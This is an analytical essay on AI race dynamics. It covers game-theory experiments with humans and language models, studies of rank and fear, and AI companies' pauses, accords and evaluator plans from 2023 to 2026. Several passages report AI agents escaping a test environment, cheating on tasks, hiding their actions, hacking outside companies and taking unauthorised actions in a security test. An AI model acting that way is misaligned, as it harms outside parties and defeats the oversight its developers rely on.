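In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned a version of Han's earlier theoretical model into a game for online volunteers. Each volunteer played a company racing an anonymous opponent for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps, and then saw each other's choice. From the fifth round on, each round had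 a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted about nine rounds.

The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

The drawback of choosing Unsafe was that the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

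If players had to pick one option for the whole race, they would earn these points on average:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. But the volunteers could choose again every round, and a lead of half a step was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, choosing Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe earns about 103 points on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe every round.

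### What predicted an unsafe choice

The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk to affect their choices. Before the race, each volunteer picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Their pick did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. A single gamble is a rough measure of taste for risk, but the result counts against the idea that people race mainly because they enjoy risk.

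The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that their first results did not fit their model. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the researchers no longer found a clear difference between the groups. The unadjusted difference looks like a response to lower risk, but the 10% group also played later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group.

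In a further exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The coefficient was 0.607, which means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times (e^0.607) as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. Because the findings from this analysis are exploratory, they need a new experiment to confirm them.

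The size of this effect depends on the method. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the rival's choice multiplied the odds by only 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This analysis may be too cautious, because the game paired strangers at random and a pair's baseline could reflect how the two had reacted to each other.

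The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out people's first-round choices. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

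Fear of falling behind is hard to detect partly because people get ahead by choosing Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders therefore include many of the people most inclined to race, which could hide a fear of falling behind among everyone else.

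Some people also seem to have been inclined to race from the start. Those who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they knew anything about their rival, had about 1.2 times the odds of choosing it later, though this result was also borderline. Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

### Four strategies

To see which habits would pay, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. It has four strategies:

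- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe:** tit for tat
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe:** tit for tat, except that the first choice is Unsafe

When players strongly favour the strategy with the highest payoff, Always Unsafe takes over at a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies the opponent takes over at 60%, and tit for tat takes over at 90%. Pham and colleagues calculate that 99%, 98% and 2% of choices would then be Unsafe. Real people's choices were far from these extremes. To match people's choices, the researchers had to make the preference for higher payoffs 200 times weaker and let players switch strategies at random more often. Because they adjusted two settings to match only three risk levels, the fit is weak evidence that people use these strategies.

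Tit for tat succeeds at 90% because it loses the race to a rival who always chooses Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it avoids the setback that the winner risks. Over nine rounds it earns 16.6 points, while the winner averages 11.8.

### Rank and fear in other contests

The volunteers who copied an Unsafe rival may have feared losing the £2, hated being beaten, or been annoyed. Fernández Domingos and Han did not measure desire for rank, but older experiments give some idea of how much that desire matters.

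Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, asked 204 finance professionals to divide a portfolio between a safe asset and a risky one in each of eight periods. The portfolio began at €90, and each professional had a one-in-five chance of receiving its final value. After each period, some of them saw an anonymous league table of their group of six. The table had no effect on their pay, and nobody else would learn who had come top. Even so, the professionals who saw it took more risk, especially if they were near the bottom. Paying professionals according to rank did not increase their risk-taking any further.

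In the final version of their study, which had 657 professionals, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) found that professionals who were behind took more risk whether or not their rank affected their pay. Students who played the same game took more risk only when rank affected pay.

So a desire for rank can make people take risks even without money or an audience. This is different from a desire for dominance, because coming top gave the professionals no power over anyone. The result may also reflect a fear of falling behind, since the people who reacted most to the ranking were those who were losing.

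Larger stakes do not seem to remove the effect of being behind. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at world and European championships. Lifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, and a heavier weight earns a better score but is more likely to end in failure. An athlete in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than he would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrank further down the ranking and disappeared after 17th place. If AI companies behave like weightlifters, those just behind the leader will take the most risk, while those with little hope of catching up will be more careful.

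The most direct test of dominance is a game in which attacking someone earns no money. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes an experiment from 2013 in which two strangers each had 1,500 yen and a button. Pressing the button cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other person and disabled their button. If neither person pressed, both kept all their money. About half of the players attacked. But when only one player had a working button, and so had no attack to fear, 1 of 26 pressed it.

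In the one-sided game, attacking left the attacker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. Anyone who wanted to be on top at another's expense could easily do so, but almost nobody attacked. With so few players, though, the true share of attackers could be as high as one in five. The 2017 experiment repeated only the two-sided game, with less money at risk, and 19% of its 176 players attacked.

### From volunteers to executives

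These experiments suggest that fear and reaction to rivals explain people's behaviour better than a taste for risk does, and they show that some people care about rank for its own sake. The results are harder to apply to the heads of AI companies. The bonus in the race experiment could not exceed £5, and a volunteer who lost it would never meet the winner. The chief executives have billions of dollars at stake, and many of them know each other, which could make them either more trusting or more hostile. Behaviour also depends on who the rival is. *War or Peace* reports that in a version of the button game with American, Chinese and Japanese students, the Chinese and Japanese players attacked each other and Americans more often than their own compatriots.

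If finance professionals care about a meaningless league table and students do not, executives who have spent years competing to build the best AI may care about rank more than online volunteers do.

The volunteers in the race experiment could not talk, make agreements or punish a rival except by racing. Students in the public goods experiments cooperated much more when they could impose fines, and executives can at least talk to each other. The race experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily racing spreads.

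The experiment's treatment of danger could bias the results in either direction, because each winner faced only the risk he had created. If a disaster would ruin both players, racing is less attractive because victory might be worthless, but restraint is also less attractive because a careless rival can still ruin a careful player. We can expect executives to watch their rivals closely, but we have no reason to think the figure of 1.8 applies to them.

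### How to separate fear from dominance

A better experiment would remove the £2 prize, because people who want the money will race for it whether or not they care about dominance. Safe and Unsafe would pay the same in each round, and Unsafe would still carry a risk of setback. The player who finished ahead would get only the power to destroy half of the other's earnings, and in a tie neither player would get it. Before playing, volunteers would fill in questionnaires on dominance and prestige motivation, like those Maner and Mead used. The experimenters could then change one rule at a time.

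| Change to the game | Someone who fears the rival's power | Someone who wants power over the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The rival can choose only Safe | Chooses Safe | Chooses Unsafe |
| The players can talk before each round | Holds back as long as the rival keeps its promises | Promises to hold back, then races |
| Both can sign an agreement that locks them into Safe | Signs | Refuses |

A person who wanted power but expected to lose would sign the agreement too, so the experimenters would also have to ask what each player thought the rival would do.

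Another group could race for a public ranking that gave the winner no power. Anyone who took risks to win that race would be seeking rank or admiration. In another version, a setback could wipe out both players' earnings. That version would separate the motives less clearly, because power over a ruined rival is worth nothing even to someone who wants power. But it would be closer to the danger from AI, and it would show whether people who race when only their own earnings are at risk stop when they could ruin everyone.

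### Language models in the same race

Companies and governments may leave some of these decisions to AI, or at least ask it for advice. In August 2026, Pham and colleagues put seven language models through the same race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. These are the shares of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
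| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but people reacted mainly to their rival's last move, which had little influence on the model. Claude Opus 5 responded to the level of risk far more strongly than people did, almost always choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

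The models' play also varied much less than people's. The researchers grouped similar races together and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among people. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. If many companies relied on the same model, their decisions would vary less than people's and could all go wrong in the same way.

The researchers gave models a short instruction saying either that their company's executive was very cautious or that the executive loved risk. Models told that the executive loved risk chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk had made almost no difference. An executive who delegates a race to AI may therefore pass on his own attitude to risk through his instructions, and the AI may follow it more consistently than his staff would.

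Unlike in many of the formal models, races did not become steadily more dangerous as the number of players grew. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, group size and risk level was tested in only ten races.

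It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but a model trained to be safe might still choose the option called Safe because of its name.

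### Dilemmas with higher stakes

*GT-HarmBench* avoids such obvious labels by describing realistic situations. In one of its 1,535 scenarios, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and counted how often each chose the action that would give the two sides the highest total payoff. The average was 61% overall, 47% in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts. Models differed widely: in prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose that action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas but 85% of stag hunts, much as a self-interested player who trusted its partner would.

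A high score is not always good for the side that uses the model. In these results, models played against copies of themselves, but a government advised by Claude Opus 4.5 could face one advised by Grok, and it would usually hold back while the other raced ahead. The benchmark also counts only the two players' payoffs, so two companies that helped each other in ways that harmed the public would get the top score.

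The models' choices also depended on how the problem was presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the better action about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time. An official who reduces an arms race to a table of payoffs before asking an AI for advice may get a more aggressive answer.

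The researchers also tried to improve the results by adding text about possible forms of cooperation. Across six models, the share of better choices rose by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%, when the text described a trusted mediator who would privately recommend an action to each side. It rose by only 3 points when the text described a binding contract.

Promises even made outcomes worse in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Once a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight on. Both sides reasoned this way, so crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The mediator worked better, but the models were simply told that it was trustworthy, whereas real rivals would first have to agree on someone they both trusted.

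## How far AI companies have restrained one another, 2023 to 2026

The heads of AI companies can talk to each other, unlike the volunteers in the race experiment, and since 2023 they and their employees have often talked about slowing down. But a company can call for restraint without practising it, and it can hold back for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

Delaying a model is an act because the company gives something up, whereas calls, proposals and promises are words that a company can drop with little consequence. An act is unilateral if the company would have done it whatever its rivals did, and reciprocal if it acted because a rival had held back or agreed to do so. A unilateral delay may make everyone safer, but it is not evidence that rivals can restrain each other. An agreement is enforceable if somebody can penalise a company for breaking it.

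### Proposals, 2023 to July 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but none of the leading laboratories paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

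Amodei has since argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world, and he thinks studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about research on the models. But companies also need ways to check that their rivals have stopped, and they could have started work on those in 2023. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* still described the tools for slowing the whole field as missing.

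Two months after the 2023 letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of a gentler limit, in which developers would agree on a cap on how fast AI could improve each year, but no yearly limit followed. It also said that an international authority would probably have to inspect the most powerful projects, and that companies could voluntarily begin doing some of what that authority would one day require.

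The safety frameworks companies began publishing in September 2023 were more concrete, but each company could rewrite its own. Anthropic's first version promised to define its fourth risk level by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but it had defined the fourth level in less detail than promised. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

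In June 2026 Anthropic returned to the idea of a pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported that the company wanted the leading developers to create a coordinated way to slow down or stop temporarily. Anthropic would not pause alone, because it thought this would change who was ahead and achieve little else. According to Quartz (2026), it wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. The day before, OpenAI had published a different view, that democratic governments must set the rules and no single company should decide the pace.

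Nobody had a way to verify a pause, so the offer committed Anthropic to nothing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

*Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. Its signers wanted US support for creating ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours.

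### Training pauses after the summer's break-ins

The companies' first training pauses of 2026 came after accidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the agents had organised themselves to escape a closed test environment, cheat on their tasks and hide what they were doing. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks.

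After incidents of its own, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In one incident, a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry saw the two pauses as a direct result of the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. One popular commentator called the pauses a possible success story for the letter, but suggested that next time the companies slow down before they lose control.

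OpenAI and Anthropic had a more urgent reason to pause: they needed to find out why their models were attacking outsiders. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but at the start of September OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers that had announced a pause. The letter may have made a pause easier to propose inside these two companies, which had endorsed it.

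The pauses also came close enough together that each company probably lost less ground to the other than if it had paused alone, though the companies had not planned this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns and that these had been ad hoc.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's plan

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. Axios quoted him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%,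 though he thought Anthropic was trying its best.

Resigning is a sacrifice for a researcher, but Anthropic could easily manage without one researcher. Coxon's influence came from the publicity, and the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown within a week.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been helping to build its successors since roughly the summer, which made progress drastically faster, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even another year or two.

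His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The others required people outside the company to agree.

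Martin notes that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI all said they agreed within 24 hours. The Associated Press reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. That weekend, Altman also said OpenAI would delay its public offering of shares because of safety concerns.

OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest example of one company matching another's restraint in this period. Altman made it in response to Amodei's essay, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was about to make it anyway. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller concession than delaying a model, and it doesn't require a company to slow its training.

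### What the evaluators have found

Amodei's plan would give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. Besides testing finished models, they would examine how the company trains them, report incidents, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz found that neither it nor OpenAI was yet giving them an employee's full access. The September accord at the White House calls for companies to use an outside auditor but does not call for embedding one.

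METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the work.

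Anthropic, the company that has done most to promote pacing, was therefore speeding up. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace a year earlier, so the estimate does not show whether the company had slowed since September. If evaluators repeated the measurement every few months at each company, they could tell rivals whether a promised slowdown was happening. Someone else would still have to act on the results, because METR cannot order a company to stop.

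### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

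- The company monitors its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and any hacking by the models themselves.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

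The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding and that no agency supervises it. The accord sets no penalties and no qualifications for auditors, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find. It also does not tell a board committee what to do about a serious problem. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the summer's break-ins. A board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously, but under the accord it could also have ignored them.

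Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promises. That would be fairly simple if a company claimed to have an outside auditor and had none. It would be much harder to show that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses. The accord also sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

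Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, along with Amazon's founder, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Amodei, who signed, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. For now the accord is a statement rather than action, although the regular meetings could help the companies learn what their rivals are doing.

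### Delays and withheld models

Companies gave up more when they delayed their own work. The table includes the summer's pauses for comparison.

| Company and act | When | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds its Mythos model back from general release | February to June 2026 | About four months | Safety, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI pauses some training | August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
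| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models | Summer | Several weeks | Its own models' unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Not stated | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | It released GPT-6.2 in November instead | Researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic delays training its next major model | November to January | At least six weeks | Protection against theft, and better alignment |
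| Anthropic keeps new frontier models out of work on stronger ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | Time to examine each model |

Amodei said that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. In an interview covered by Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during its security work.

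Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is the most interesting case because, according to Amodei, the company was responding neither to an incident nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. It used the time to build restricted computing clusters, from which a model would be harder to steal. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another while testing continued. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January.

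Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready. The essay also notes that the company had already told investors about the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) confirms that the October filing described a postponement of more than a month to guard against theft. The earlier disclosure makes it less likely that the delay was a response to the public debate in November, but it makes the delay itself more believable, since a company can be sued for lying in a share prospectus. Evaluators inside the company could settle the remaining doubt by reporting when training began.

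If the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks, and the company otherwise moved twice as fast as the year before, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress (2 × 46/52). The true reduction would be smaller, because the company continued with smaller research projects. Amodei still calls six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

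The 14-day wait is a weaker restraint. If a company took 90 days to build each generation and needed its newest model to start on the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lengthen it by 67% to 100%. Anthropic can also keep using older models during the wait. Safety work is exempt, so the company will have to decide which projects count as safety.

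### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic announced these measures on the same day that OpenAI published its own statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and embedded evaluators, limit AI's use in building its successors, and let regulators block dangerous training. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would determine this. Before Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February, the policy had at least tied the company's promise to pause to particular dangers.

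OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To help establish a common measure, it decided to publish its own progress on perplexity, even though rivals could learn from the figures.

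Publishing those figures is a small unilateral step that competitors could copy. Otherwise, OpenAI's proposal is less specific than its 2023 proposal, which included a yearly limit and an authority that could carry out inspections.

OpenAI also says that it makes important safety decisions, such as its September training pause, without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and tit for tat cannot work without that knowledge.

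Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that same week that there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. Some existing laws require companies to publish safety plans but don't limit how fast they can train models.

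### The pull of the market

The companies kept selling stronger models throughout the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make its AI more capable and independent. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, and both companies also released cheaper ones. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

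The calls for pacing could still have been sincere despite these releases. A company could sell a model it finished months ago while training the next one more slowly, and Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But new models bring in the revenue that pays for further training, so steady releases make it easier to resume training at full speed.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a business that would suffer from a long slowdown. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of the work of building AI. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The $81 billion from November's share sale could pay for more safety work, but new shareholders will also expect growth.

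One enforceable agreement between rivals commits them to expand. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, or about $4.3 billion for six weeks. Anthropic could use the machines to serve customers during a training delay, but bills that large give it a strong reason to keep attracting customers. The payments also give SpaceXAI a reason to want Anthropic to grow.

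Investors did not punish Anthropic for its six-week delay. AI stocks had fallen after September's calls for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November. The rise does not show that investors liked the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. Investors may also have thought the delay was too short to matter.

OpenAI had less room to give up income. On 3 December, three days after the company's statement on human control, Brockman told employees that revenue would replace the number of weekly users as their most important business measure. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion since September, about 20% below its internal goal. The Turkish report *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (NTV, 2026) adds that Brockman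 wanted most projects to produce results within about six months, and that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026.

Brockman also wrote that the company should resist commercial pressures that interfered with its mission. The memo could even slow the race a little, because computers that serve paying customers are not training the next model. But a company missing its revenue targets will find it harder to afford another pause, especially if its rivals keep working.

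### Who was responding to whom?

If the companies were restraining one another, we would expect one company's delay to lead to another's. In September, Anthropic did not visibly match two delays by OpenAI. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, while Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Altman also postponed OpenAI's share offering, while Anthropic went ahead with its own. However, OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait, and selling shares is not the same as racing.

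Anthropic's training delay, which it disclosed on 26 October, four weeks after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best candidate for a reciprocal act that required a sacrifice. OpenAI's difficulties may have made the decision easier, because a delay is less risky when the nearest competitor is also having trouble. But Anthropic cited its own security and alignment as the reasons, and it did not make the delay depend on what OpenAI did next.

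That silence is weak evidence that the companies acted independently. Since 18 September they have faced the subscribers' lawsuit, which accuses them of agreeing to slow down. An executive who said he had delayed a model because a rival delayed one would give the plaintiffs evidence. Companies therefore have a legal reason to describe every delay as independent, whether or not it was.

Pressure from employees may explain more of the companies' restraint than pressure from rivals. Researchers raised concerns before the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, and many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that their companies' strongest internal models were no longer safe to release. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of that reporting when he announced the delay.

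The steps that rivals have clearly matched so far required little sacrifice. They have endorsed the same statement, promised to admit evaluators and signed the same accord. This fits the earlier account of the race to the top, because a company that matched a rival's delay could lose its place in the race.

A better test may come in January, when Anthropic decides whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it extends the delay, OpenAI or Google then postpones a comparable project, and evaluators at both companies confirm the dates, that would be the first clear case of one company's restraint leading a rival to make a sacrifice.

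## Whether the United States and China can restrain each other

If the leading American companies matched one another's delays, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. A six-week pause would use up about a third of the American lead if Chinese developers are four months behind, which is roughly the gap between the best open and closed models. If American companies instead halved their speed and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last eight months. American companies can therefore delay briefly without an agreement with China and still stay ahead, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

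The lead might shrink more slowly than that. In September, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, a slowdown in America would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

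### The security dilemma

States that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states respond by arming, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress frightens neighbouring countries less than a tank does because it can't cross a border. AI is more like the tank, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's. Whether AI also favours the attacker depends on how much a country could do to its rivals with a lead of a few months, which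 nobody knows.

The dispute over chips follows Jervis's pattern, and each government can describe its own steps as defensive. Washington restricts China's access to the best AI chips because it fears what China would do with them, and Chinese companies respond by developing their own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that these companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they may buy under licence. He thought their own chips were probably many years behind. On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

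Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how China could cooperate on the safety of frontier models while the United States restricts the computing power it needs to build them. The restrictions give the United States something to bargain with, but they also give China a reason to distrust any deal.

Jervis's explanation fits only if both governments mainly want security. If one of them wants dominance, the other is right to be afraid, and reassurance would be a mistake. The two motives can produce the same behaviour, as with OpenAI's founders.

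### Competing for rank

States also compete for status. In April 1961, a week after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". He wanted a contest that America could win in public, and he chose a Moon landing.

Some evidence suggests that states become more aggressive when they are denied status. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon measured each country's recognition by the exchange of diplomats. Countries that received less recognition than their power would predict were more likely to start conflicts. Diplomatic exchange is a rough measure of recognition, and the study did not cover AI.

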